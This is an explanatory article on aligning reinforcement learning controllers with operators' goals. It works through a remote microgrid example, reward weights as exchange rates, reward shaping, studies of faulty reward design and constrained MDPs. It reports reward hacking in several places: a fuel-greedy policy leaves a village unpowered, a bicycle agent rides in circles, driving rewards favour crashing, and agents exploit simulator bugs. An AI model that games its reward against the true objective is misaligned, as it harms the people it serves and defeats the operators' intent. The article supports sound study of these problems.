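# Aligning reinforcement learning agents with operational goals under tight constraints and uncertainty

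## What does it mean for a learned policy to serve an operational goal?

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning that trains a program, called the agent, to choose actions that bring a high numerical reward through trial and error. Researchers have applied it to robots, satellite communications, medical treatment and power systems. The people who run these systems have goals and limits that the reward usually captures only in part. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) calls the general difficulty of getting an agent to behave as its user intends the "agent alignment problem". The problem mostly doesn't arise in games because they come with a score, but someone has to write the reward for a power plant, and the agent then optimises whatever that person wrote.

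### A microgrid as a decision problem

A remote microgrid is a small power system for a community with no connection to the main grid. *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids* (Nekoei, Blondin-Massé et al., 2026) uses a year of measurements from real microgrids to train a controller for a simulated village with a wind turbine, two diesel generators and a battery. The operator wants to burn little fuel, never lose supply and avoid wearing out the generators. Demand ranged from 180 to 540 kW and averaged 320 kW, while available wind power ranged from 0 to 400 kW and averaged 272 kW.

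In the model, a running generator burns 10 litres of fuel an hour plus a quarter of a litre for each kilowatt-hour it produces. One generator supplying 320 kW burns 90 litres an hour, while two sharing that load burn 100. Running as few generators as possible and relying on the wind and the battery uses the least fuel, but it is also the plan most likely to leave the village without power.

The *state* is everything about the system at one moment that affects what happens next. Here it includes the battery's charge, whether each generator is off, warming up, running or cooling down, and the current wind and demand. The *action* is what the agent chooses in that state. Every minute, the agent decides whether to start a generator, stop one or do neither, and how hard to charge or discharge the battery. *Transition probabilities*, written $p(s' \mid s, a)$, give the chance of each next state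 $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The generators and the battery respond predictably, so the randomness comes from wind and demand, which the agent cannot influence. The agent receives their current values and a forecast for the next seven and a half hours.

A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, given what it observes. The *reward* $R(s,a)$ is a number attached to each step. Nekoei and colleagues used the negative of the litres of fuel burnt plus a weighted measure of battery wear, and let the utility choose the weight. States, actions, transition probabilities and reward together make a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. To satisfy this, the state has to include a record of a generator's last 48 hours of operation, because one of the operating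 rules caps its average output over that period.

The *return* is the total reward collected over time. It usually includes a *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. With one-minute steps and $\gamma = 0.999$, a litre saved an hour from now counts for 94% of a litre saved now, and a litre saved tomorrow for about 24%. Damage that appears next month counts for practically nothing unless the reward penalises it when the agent causes it. Whoever sets $\gamma$ is therefore making an assumption about how much the operator cares about the future.

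### Expected return as an average

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write the expected return of a policy as

$$J(\pi, R) = (1-\gamma)\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the factor in front turns the sum into a weighted average reward per step. The *occupancy measure* is the share of discounted time that the policy spends in each state taking each action:

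$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}\{s_t = s,\ a_t = a\}\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals one when the statement in the braces is true and zero otherwise. At any step, the reward equals the sum over all state-action pairs of $R(s,a)$ times this indicator, because exactly one pair occurs. Substitute that sum into the first formula, change the order of summation, and the quantity multiplying each $R(s,a)$ is $\mu_\pi(s,a)$. So

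$$J(\pi, R) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a).$$

Expected return is the average reward under the occupancy measure. Suppose a policy spends 30% of its discounted time with both generators off, 60% with one running at 200 kW, and 10% with two supplying a total of 400 kW. The generators burn 0, 60 and 120 litres of fuel an hour in these three conditions, so the average is 48 litres an hour. If the operator changes the reward function, the occupancy measure stays the same for the same policy, but its expected return can change because the same shares of time now weight different rewards.

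Dividing $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ by the total share of time spent in state $s$ recovers the policy's probability of each action there. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes solving a finite decision problem by finding the best achievable occupancy measure and then computing the policy from it. Because the microgrid agent trains in one-day episodes of 1,440 steps, it needs the fixed-horizon version given in *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024), where each step has its own occupancy measure and the expected total reward is the sum over steps.

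### Goals, proxies, costs and budgets

The *true objective* is what the operator wants, called the "true reward" when someone has to compute it. The *proxy reward* is the reward function the agent trains on. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers pick a proxy because it tracks the true objective under the behaviour they have in mind. For example, fuel burnt is a sensible proxy in a village where cautious staff run the power plant, because they keep the lights on whatever happens, so burning less fuel means they are running the plant better.

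Minimising fuel use stops being a sensible goal once a policy is free to switch off all the generators. One of the hand-written rules that Nekoei and colleagues tested, called "fuel-greedy", stops the generators whenever it can, charges the battery from surplus wind and discharges it otherwise. Without the safeguard against future shortages, it burned hardly any fuel and often failed to meet demand. A learning agent that behaved the same way would be *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the proxy reward while doing badly on the true objective.

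One fix is to add the missing item to the reward. *Lifelong Control of Off-grid Microgrid with Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes a price in euros for each kilowatt-hour of unserved demand, alongside prices for fuel and curtailed generation. Unserved demand, unlike fuel, has no market price, so somebody has to guess one.

The other repair keeps the item out of the reward. A *cost* is a separate signal that measures use of a limited quantity or breach of a rule, for example 1 for every minute in which supply falls short. The *budget* $d$ is the most of it that the operator allows. A policy is *feasible* if its expected cost stays within the budget, or within every budget if there are several. Maximising return over feasible policies is a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP):

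$$\max_\pi J(\pi, R) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi, c) \le d.$$

Expected cost is an average under the same occupancy measure, so reward and cost are two readings of one distribution.

Control engineers often use a stricter definition of feasibility. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes states that satisfy the limits now from states in which the policy will keep satisfying them. The microgrid satisfies every limit when both generators are off, the battery is at its emergency floor and 300 kW of wind exactly meets demand. But if the wind then drops by 250 kW, the village goes short, because each generator delivers only 100 kW during its three-minute warm-up. The mistake was letting the battery run down earlier with both generators off.

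Finally, the *base policy* is an existing, acceptable way of operating, used as the standard of comparison. For these villages, Nekoei and colleagues reproduced a rule already in industrial use. It always keeps one generator on, and starts the second once the first has spent five minutes above 90% of its available power. This is wasteful on windy nights, but operators know how the rule behaves. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) calls the same idea a "reference policy" and treats the true reward as hidden from the agent. When the true reward can't be observed, performing at least as well as the current policy is often the most definite standard an operator has.

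### What tight limits change

*Reinforcement learning with distance-based incentive/penalty (DIP) updates* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2020) describes a grid-connected microgrid as a "highly constrained" control problem. Supply must equal demand at every step. Generators have minimum and maximum outputs and limits on how fast their output can change, and the battery's limits depend on how full it is. The permitted actions therefore change with the state, so an action available at noon may be impossible at one o'clock.

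The *Slater constant* measures how tight a problem is. It is the gap between the budget and the lowest expected cost that any policy can reach. If the operator allows ten minutes of shortage a year and no policy can get below nine, the gap is one minute. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) treats this constant as a measure of the size of the feasible region and of how hard the problem is to solve. Intuitively, a narrow gap requires precise estimates. An agent that knows yearly shortage only to within three minutes cannot tell whether the nine-minute policy is feasible. If the gap is negative, no algorithm can find a feasible policy, and the operator has to buy another generator or relax the limit.

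A learned policy can also exceed a limit slightly. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes relaxed feasibility, which tolerates a small violation, from strict feasibility, which tolerates none. The difference matters because the best policies tend to sit exactly on the limit. In *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove that in finite problems with one budget, if some policy is feasible but no policy that would be best without the budget is, then every best feasible policy uses the whole budget.

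The proof rests on the averaging identity. Suppose the budget is ten minutes of shortage a year, a careful policy has an expected six minutes, and the policy that burns the least fuel, ignoring the budget, has 406. If we choose between them at random at the start of each year, with a 1% chance of running the fuel-saving policy, expected shortage is $0.99 \times 6 + 0.01 \times 406 = 10$ minutes. This mixture is within budget and has lower expected fuel use than the careful policy, so the careful policy is not the best feasible one. The same argument applies to any policy that leaves part of the budget unused.

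Fan and colleagues note that the theorem covers all stationary policies, meaning those whose rule does not change over time, and that it applies to a neural network only if the network can represent the best of them. The practical risk is that successful optimisation uses up the slack a cautious human operator would have kept, so that a small error in the model or in the measured cost breaches the constraint.

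### What randomness changes

A fixed policy run for two years will produce different results each year. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) attributes the randomness in a policy's return to the environment and to the policy's own random choices. Expected return averages over all of this randomness.

With the coin toss, the village loses six minutes of supply in 99 years out of 100 and nearly seven hours in the remaining year. Another policy might lose ten minutes every year. Both have an expected shortage of ten minutes, so both are feasible, but hardly any operator would be indifferent between them. The identity in terms of $\mu_\pi$ cannot distinguish them on this cost, because it gives expectations and does not show how the minutes of shortage cluster.

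A goal for a random system has to specify which feature of the distribution of outcomes matters. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023) calls the expected return a single-number summary of a much richer object, and mentions the variance and the probability of falling below a threshold as alternatives. An operator might instead care about the average over the worst few years. These measures can rank the same two policies in opposite orders. Some are also much harder to check than others, since a year of wind data contains very little evidence about a once-in-a-century winter.

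### Three faults that look the same from outside

Suppose the new controller goes live and the village loses power for twenty minutes in the first week. The agent may have failed to optimise its reward. It may have optimised well, but with a wrong reward or constraint. Or the optimisation, reward and constraints may all have been fine, but the simulator in which it trained was inaccurate. Each fault needs a different repair, but operators cannot tell from the outage alone which one caused it.

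Ng's Stanford lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, give a test for distinguishing the possible reasons a learned policy performs badly. His example is an autonomous helicopter that flies much worse than its human pilot. The helicopter should fly well if the simulator is accurate, the algorithm minimises its cost function, and minimising that function amounts to good flying. Since it flies badly, at least one of these three assumptions is false.

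The same test applies to the microgrid, with the base policy in place of the pilot. The first step is to run the learned policy in simulation. If it maintains supply there but fails in the village, the simulator is at fault. If it also fails in simulation, the next step is to score both policies on the proxy reward. For example, the reward might measure only fuel use, and the base policy might burn 900 litres a day. If the learned policy burns 1,000, the fault is in the learning, because the algorithm missed an available policy that scores better. If it burns 700 and still loses supply, the fault is in the reward, which ranks the worse policy higher.

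Whether a policy keeps the lights on is a judgement about the true objective, so the simulator has to record shortages even when the reward ignores them. A policy that scores better but operates worse shows directly that the reward is flawed. Finding a learning problem does not rule out a flaw in the reward, because a stronger algorithm may find one that the weaker algorithm missed. In a constrained problem, the comparison must also cover the constraint costs, since a base policy that exceeds the budget may score higher without proving anything about the learner.

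A policy that exploits simulator bugs can look excellent until it is deployed, so these faults tend to be discovered last. Leike and colleagues list exploiting such bugs among the degenerate solutions that an aligned agent should avoid. *Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world* (Garau-Luis, Crawley and Cameron, 2021) found that researchers had tested their methods mostly in simulation and had largely ignored day-to-day operation.

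An operator who wants to put a learned policy in charge of a real village must settle several questions, roughly in this order. The first is how to turn the operational goal into a reward function. The next are whether a limit should be a penalty in that reward or a separate constraint, what the constraint should guarantee when outcomes are random, and how to enforce a rule that must never be broken. The operator then needs to know how a policy can score well and still fail its purpose, how to detect this before and after deployment, and how to correct a bad reward or make it less harmful. The last questions are how well constrained agents have met operational goals in practice, what the evidence supports, and what remains unsettled.

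## How is an operational goal turned into a reward function?

The microgrid operator can state its goals in a sentence, but a learning algorithm needs a numerical reward for every minute of operation. Turning the goals into that reward takes several decisions. Most of them depend on what the operator values, so an engineer can't settle them by studying the equipment.

### From outcomes to one number

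The first step is to list which outcomes matter, and to whom. For a driverless car, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians would weigh these items differently. Any outcome left off the list gets a weight of zero. For instance, a reward that covers only progress doesn't penalize harsh braking.

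Each outcome then needs a signal that instruments can record, and the obvious signal is often subtly wrong. Knox and colleagues consider measuring a taxi service's progress as the share of the route covered. A service that always drops its passengers halfway then scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, although they would much rather commute with the second. Similarly, in the microgrid, counting kilowatt-hours of unserved demand treats an hour without 100 kW and twenty minutes without 300 kW as equally bad. Counting minutes of shortage makes the first three times worse, and counting blackouts makes both equal to an outage that lasts all day. Each signal is defensible, but an agent that optimises one of them will tend to shift its shortages into the form that signal counts least.

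Some signals also depend on other people's behaviour. California requires companies testing driverless cars to report miles driven per "disengagement", an occasion when the autonomous mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that a safety driver who takes over readily can worsen this figure while improving miles driven per collision.

The next step is to put the signals on a common scale, because quantities in different units, such as litres and kilowatt-hours, can't be added. Knox and colleagues suggest money, and were surprised by how many outcomes already have a price. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure that agencies use to value small reductions in the risk of death. Other outcomes are harder to convert, such as the penalties for breaking traffic law, which include fines,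 time in court and possibly prison.

The usual last step is a weighted sum. For the microgrid it could be

$$R = -\,(f + w_u\,u + w_g\,g),$$

where $f$ is the litres of fuel burnt in a minute, $u$ the kilowatt-hours of unserved demand and $g$ the number of generator starts. The weights $w_u$ and $w_g$ convert the other two signals into litres.

### Weights as exchange rates

Each weight sets an exchange rate between its term and fuel. If $w_u = 2$, the agent will accept one kilowatt-hour of unserved demand to save anything more than two litres of fuel. If $w_g = 5$, it will accept one more generator start to save anything more than five litres. Together, these weights make one generator start worth 2.5 kWh of unserved demand, a rate the operator may never have considered. Only the ratios matter, so doubling every term in the reward, including fuel, does not change the best policy.

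An operator can test a weight by asking how much fuel a blackout would have to save to be worth causing. Suppose that fuel costs €1.50 a litre and that someone has guessed a price of €3 for each kilowatt-hour of unserved demand, which gives $w_u = 2$. A twenty-minute blackout when the village needs 300 kW leaves 100 kWh unserved, so the agent's penalty is the same as for burning 200 litres of fuel. Causing the blackout therefore improves the return if it saves more than 200 litres.

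We can judge whether a 200-litre penalty for a twenty-minute blackout is large by comparing it with the fuel used to prevent one. In the model described earlier, keeping the second generator running as a spare burns an extra 10 litres an hour. Suppose the village has a probability $q$ of a twenty-minute blackout in any given hour without the spare, and none with it. Ignoring the little fuel saved during a blackout, the spare is worth running only if $200q > 10$, or $q > 5\%$. At any lower risk, the agent does best by leaving the spare off, even if that means a blackout almost every day.

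The calculation is more useful in reverse, because most people have no idea what value to put on a kilowatt-hour of lost supply, but an experienced operator can probably say how long they would run a spare generator to avoid a blackout. An operator who would rather run the spare all year than suffer a single blackout values that blackout at no less than $8{,}760 \times 10 = 87{,}600$ litres of fuel. If the blackout loses 100 kWh, this is 876 litres per kilowatt-hour, or about €1,300, which is 438 times the first guess.

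A generator burns at least a quarter of a litre of fuel per kilowatt-hour, so if $w_u$ is below 0.25, running one always lowers the reward. The best policy is then to supply the village only from wind and the battery, and to leave it without power the rest of the time.

A weighted sum assumes that the trade-off between objectives is constant, so the tenth blackout of the winter adds the same penalty as the first. It also allows a large enough gain on one objective to offset any loss on another. The next section discusses whether any weight can enforce a firm limit.

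The discount factor also sets an exchange rate between fuel now and fuel later. At the earlier value of 0.999 per minute, a blackout tomorrow that is treated as equivalent to 200 litres of fuel counts for 47 litres today. The agent would therefore drain the battery tonight to save 50 litres, even if this made a blackout certain at the same time tomorrow. If the operator wants tomorrow's consequences to keep 90% of their weight, $\gamma$ has to be $0.9^{1/1440}$, or about 0.99993.

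Engineers often choose the discount factor $\gamma$ to make learning easier, since a lower value shortens the horizon, but this choice also changes which policy is best. Nearly all the driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed discounted future reward, although the usual advice for tasks with a natural end is to leave discounting out of the problem statement.

### What published reward functions accept

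Knox and colleagues developed eight sanity checks that a designer can apply to a reward function without training anything, apart from the fourth:

1. Does the reward include hints about how to behave, with no guarantee that the hints are harmless?
2. Does it rank two outcomes in the opposite order from the one people agree on?
3. How much risk does it accept, according to an indifference calculation?
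4. Do trained policies show bad behaviour that the reward encourages?
5. Does it leave out an outcome that matters?
6. Does it count the same outcome twice, for example by penalising both collisions and repair costs?
7. Did the designers tune it by watching how well the agent learned?
8. Have they left the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step or the conditions that end an episode unstated?

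Failing any of the first four checks shows a fault in the reward, while failing any of the others is a warning. The authors applied the checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them in detail. Only one of the ten described its problem completely, so the authors wrote to the researchers behind the other nine for the missing details.

For the second check, they compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the car that crashed the higher return. One of the seven, published with the driving simulator CARLA, adds 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage, so wrecking the car cancels out only a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. The authors estimate that the drive ending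 in a crash scores 501 and the parked car scores 0. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL (2025)* turns such comparisons into a metric, which is only as reliable as the preferences people state.

The remaining two reward functions went on to the third check. Isele and colleagues had published one of them in 2018 for a car crossing an intersection. It subtracts 0.01 for every fifth of a second, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed a four-second crossing, which scores $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. Waiting until the 20-second limit scores $-1$, and crashing halfway scores $-10.1$. If a crossing succeeds with probability $p$, driving and waiting have the same expected return when

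$$-1 = 0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p),$$

which gives $p = 0.835$. The reward therefore favours driving as long as fewer than about one attempt in six ends in a crash. Since the crossing is only about 20 metres long, this works out at one collision every 0.11 km. The other reward function, from a system called LeTS-Drive, came out at one collision every 1.02 km.

Knox and colleagues estimated how far a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver travels between collisions, as a benchmark for the nine reward functions. Even under the strictest function, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver would be acceptable.

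These figures show how much crashing the rewards would allow, and the trained cars may have crashed less. They also depend on guesses about route lengths and speeds, and the human figures count only collisions reported to the police. One of the seven rewards that favoured crashing came from a racing game, so road safety is the wrong standard for it. But the gap is a factor of 2,000, so the estimates could be well off without closing it.

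The designers could defend a small collision penalty on the grounds that a large one can teach an agent that still drives badly never to move, just as a large blackout penalty could teach the microgrid agent to run both generators all the time. Knox and colleagues reply that this makes the penalty depend on how well the agent drives, whereas a reward that defines the task should stay fixed. They suggest starting from a better policy, or setting the true penalty first and temporarily training with a smaller one that rises to the true value as the agent improves.

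### Rewards along the way

An agent can receive its reward at the end of a task or along the way. A reward given every minute can easily account for fuel because the generators burn it every minute. Driving is harder because most of the value of a trip comes from arriving. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise may wander at random for a very long time before it receives a nonzero reward to learn from.

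Designers therefore often add rewards for behaviour that usually leads to success, a practice called *reward shaping*. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 driving publications, which rewarded cars for things like staying near the centre of the lane or penalised them for changing lanes. Such rewards and penalties are sensible most of the time, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them".

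Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe a well-known failure in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned a reward on half of each lap and received no penalty on the other half.

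The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduce the problem to a row of positions leading to a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and every other move gives −1. If the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so going back and forth gains 1 each time. Without discounting, doing this for long enough yields more reward than reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move away, a step forward and a step back total −2, as they did before the shaping.

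Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this kind of repair works in general. The designer chooses a *potential* $\varphi(s)$, a number for each state that is higher in more promising states, and adds to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\varphi(s') - \varphi(s).$$

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted shaping rewards over the first $T$ steps:

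$$\big[\gamma\varphi(s_1) - \varphi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\varphi(s_2) - \gamma\varphi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \big[\gamma^T\varphi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\varphi(s_{T-1})\big].$$

The term $\gamma\varphi(s_1)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every other term between the first state and the last. The sum telescopes to

$$\gamma^T\varphi(s_T) - \varphi(s_0).$$

If $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\varphi$ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. Only $-\varphi(s_0)$ remains, so in the notation used earlier

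$$J(\pi, R+F) = J(\pi, R) - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi(s_0)].$$

The policy does not affect which state it starts in, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, even among suboptimal ones, which matters because real algorithms rarely find the optimum.

For the bicycle, $\varphi$ could be minus the distance to the goal. Riding away would then lose the reward earned by riding towards the goal, so circling would bring no advantage. For the microgrid, $\varphi$ could be the fuel that the battery's stored energy will save, at a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour. Storing 100 kWh would earn about 25 litres' worth of reward straight away, and using it would take about the same amount back. If the agent earned a bonus for charging and lost nothing for discharging, it could collect reward by charging and discharging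 the battery all day, just as a bicycle agent rewarded only for progress could by riding in circles.

The guarantee can fail if an episode stops after $T$ steps, because the term $\gamma^T\varphi(s_T)$ remains and depends on the final state the policy reaches. In a one-day microgrid episode with $\gamma = 0.999$, an agent whose potential is based on battery charge would get an extra reward for having a full battery in the final minute, equal to 24% of that state's potential. Setting $\varphi$ to zero at the end of every episode removes this term.

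Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy come out best, unless the designer knows something more about the problem. The ideal potential would give each state the best return achievable from it, but knowing those returns would mean having already solved the problem. A rough estimate can still help. Klassen describes a grid world in which each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. The potential is the negative of the approximate number of steps left, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

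Many algorithms store a *Q-value* for each state and action, which estimates the return that will follow. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose initial Q-values already include the potential. This kind of shaping therefore gives the agent better initial estimates without changing its goal.

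*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which tests the method on a simulated humanoid runner, notes that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics used direct shaping, with no guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. Knox and colleagues studied eight shaped driving rewards in detail, and none came with a description that separated the shaping from the true reward, so nobody can check whether the shaping changed the task. Even potential-based shaping can't fix a mistake in the underlying reward. If that reward wrongly treats a blackout as equivalent to 200 litres, adding a potential won't correct the figure.

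### Tuning a reward by trial and error

Few designers go through these steps in order. Most write down a plausible reward, train an agent, watch what it does and change the numbers until they like the result. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function this way. Knox and colleagues found the same approach in all eight of the driving publications whose design process they could learn about.

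Booth and colleagues studied the consequences in a small world where the true objective is easy to measure. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The true objective is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

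The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions using Q-learning, a simple algorithm that updates a table of Q-values. They ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed during training, then changed one training setting and ranked them again. The two rankings would be similar if the quality of a reward function didn't depend on these settings. They measured similarity with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11.

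One function gave a reward of 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and $-1$ otherwise. Agents trained on it with a discount factor of 0.8 were well fed for an average of roughly 87,000 to 102,000 steps out of 400,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, the average was between 5,000 and 20,000.

Switching algorithms had similar effects. Training takes longer with algorithms that use neural networks, so here the researchers tested 107 reward functions written by people. Across six pairs of algorithms, tau ranged from $-0.08$ to 0.25. Only one pair had the same best reward function, which was the true objective, giving 1 for each well-fed step and 0 for any other.

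A designer who tunes a reward by watching one algorithm under one group of settings is *overfitting* the reward, because part of the tuning compensates for that algorithm's weaknesses. When someone later upgrades the algorithm or trains it for longer, these adjustments stay in the reward and may be useless or harmful. The tuning also gives the original algorithm an unfair advantage in comparisons with others.

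Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Participants had an hour, and those whose agents finished in the top ten got a $10 bonus. All the available algorithms could learn from the true objective directly, but 97% of the participants shaped the reward. When food and water were in opposite corners, 53% of the submitted reward functions had an optimal policy that did worse on the true objective than the best possible policy, so even a perfect algorithm would not have learned the best policy from them.

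The researchers could check for overfitting in 22 participants and found it in 15, who had each tried and abandoned a reward function that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a function that produced about 138,000 well-fed steps with one of these algorithms and submitted another that produced about 1,000.

The participants' comments suggest why so many rewards were invalid. Most participants (83%) scored each situation by how good it seemed. One decided that being neither hungry nor thirsty deserved 1, being hungry but not thirsty deserved 0.3, and being both deserved $-1$. But the agent adds up its rewards over time, so the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at every step. Only 30% of the participants said anything that showed they had considered how rewards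 accumulate. An engineer who gave the microgrid agent a point for every minute with a full battery would make the same mistake, since the agent might burn diesel just to keep the battery full.

The study covers one toy problem, an hour's work and a group that included seven undergraduates, so its percentages may not carry over to professional teams. Still, its reward had only four numbers. A reward for a power plant has more terms, and usually nobody can compute the optimal policy to check the reward.

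Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in reward design in two cases. A designer can tune a shaping reward that is kept separate from the true reward, since that changes only how the agent learns. A designer can also revise the true reward when an agent's behaviour reveals something about the task that they had overlooked. For example, the designer might raise the penalty for a blackout because the operator has realised how much damage blackouts do, but raising it because the current algorithm learns faster that way would overfit the reward to that algorithm.

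### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write reward functions as computer code, which automates much of the work of drafting and revising them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design (2026)* and *ROOT (2026)* both cite RF-Agent, in which a language-model agent searches through a tree of candidate rewards, and REvolve, which evolves candidates using human feedback. Automating this work doesn't necessarily produce better-designed rewards.

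How well an automated search avoids faulty rewards depends on how it picks the winner. A search that scores each candidate by measuring the true objective can reject the reward that leaves the agent drinking for ever, provided the tests include a layout in which the fault appears. If it trains every candidate with the same algorithm, it can overfit to that algorithm just as a person can, and it can try far more candidates. Booth and colleagues are also concerned that automated methods usually settle on a reward first and then optimise the rest of the system around it, and they suggest that searching for both together may work better.

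An automated search also can't discover the exchange rates. A language model can write the microgrid's reward in seconds, but someone who knows what a blackout does to that village has to supply the figure of 876 litres per kilowatt-hour. To show that these systems reduce misdesign, researchers would have to measure how well their rewards and human-written ones serve the true objective, using algorithms and operating conditions that weren't used in the search. Without that evidence, an operator can expect a language model to save labour but should put its rewards through the same checks as anyone else's.

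## Should an operating limit be a penalty in the reward or a separate constraint?

An operator who will accept ten minutes of lost supply a year can build that limit into training as a penalty or as a constraint. A penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every minute of shortage. A constraint leaves the reward unchanged and requires expected shortage to stay within ten minutes a year. An operator who uses a penalty has to choose its size before training and finds out only afterwards how many minutes of shortage result. A constraint lets the operator set the number of minutes directly, and the training algorithm then has to find how heavily to weigh each minute of shortage to meet that limit.

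A penalty in the reward and a separate constraint are nearly equivalent, but the exception matters in practice. For almost every operating limit, some penalty weight makes the agent stop exactly at that limit.

### The constrained problem as a linear program

A *linear program* maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. Computers routinely solve large ones. A CMDP with finitely many states and actions can be written as a linear program if we know the transition probabilities. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) credits this result to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman.

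The trick is to choose the occupancy measure directly and leave the policy for later. Write $x(s,a)$ for the occupancy measure and $p_0(s)$ for the probability of starting in $s$. The program is

$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,R(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le d,$$

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} x(s',a')\,p(s \mid s',a') \ \text{ for every } s, \qquad x \ge 0.$$

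The second line is a balance condition, which requires the time spent in each state to equal the time from starting there plus the time that flows in from other states. Without this condition, the solver could return a solution in which the microgrid's battery is full all year but never charged. Szepesvári shows that every $x$ satisfying the balance condition is the occupancy measure of some policy that depends only on the current state. So the best policy for a CMDP never needs to depend on the past, although it may need to choose actions at random.

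Singh, Gupta and Shroff give a typical use in *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. A battery-powered radio has to send packets over an unreliable channel, using as little power as possible while keeping the average queue below a limit. An engineer who knew how reliable the channel was could solve the linear program. Operators seldom know this, so the agent has to learn it while spending power and letting packets queue.

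### Two states and a limit

Szepesvári uses a small example to show what a limit changes. An agent starts in a left or right state. On the left, it can stay for a reward of 0 or move right for a reward of 1. On the right, it can only stay, also for a reward of 1. A second signal limits how often the agent moves by assigning a cost of 1 to moving, 0 to staying on the left, and −1 to being on the right. The cost budget is zero, so on average the agent may not move more often than it starts on the right.

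Let the discount factor be 0, so that only the first step counts, and let the agent start on the left with probability 0.75. The only decision is $p$, the probability of staying when on the left. The expected reward and cost are

$$J(p, R) = 0.75(1-p) + 0.25 = 1 - 0.75p, \qquad J(p, c) = 0.75(1-p) - 0.25 = 0.5 - 0.75p.$$

Reward falls as $p$ rises, so the agent should stay as rarely as the budget allows. The cost is at most zero when $p \ge 2/3$. The best feasible policy therefore stays two times out of three and earns $1 - 0.75 \times 2/3 = 0.5$.

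A *deterministic* policy, which always takes the same action in a given state, has only two options. Always moving earns 1 but has a cost of 0.5, which breaks the limit. Always staying keeps within the limit and earns 0.25, half of what the best randomised policy earns.

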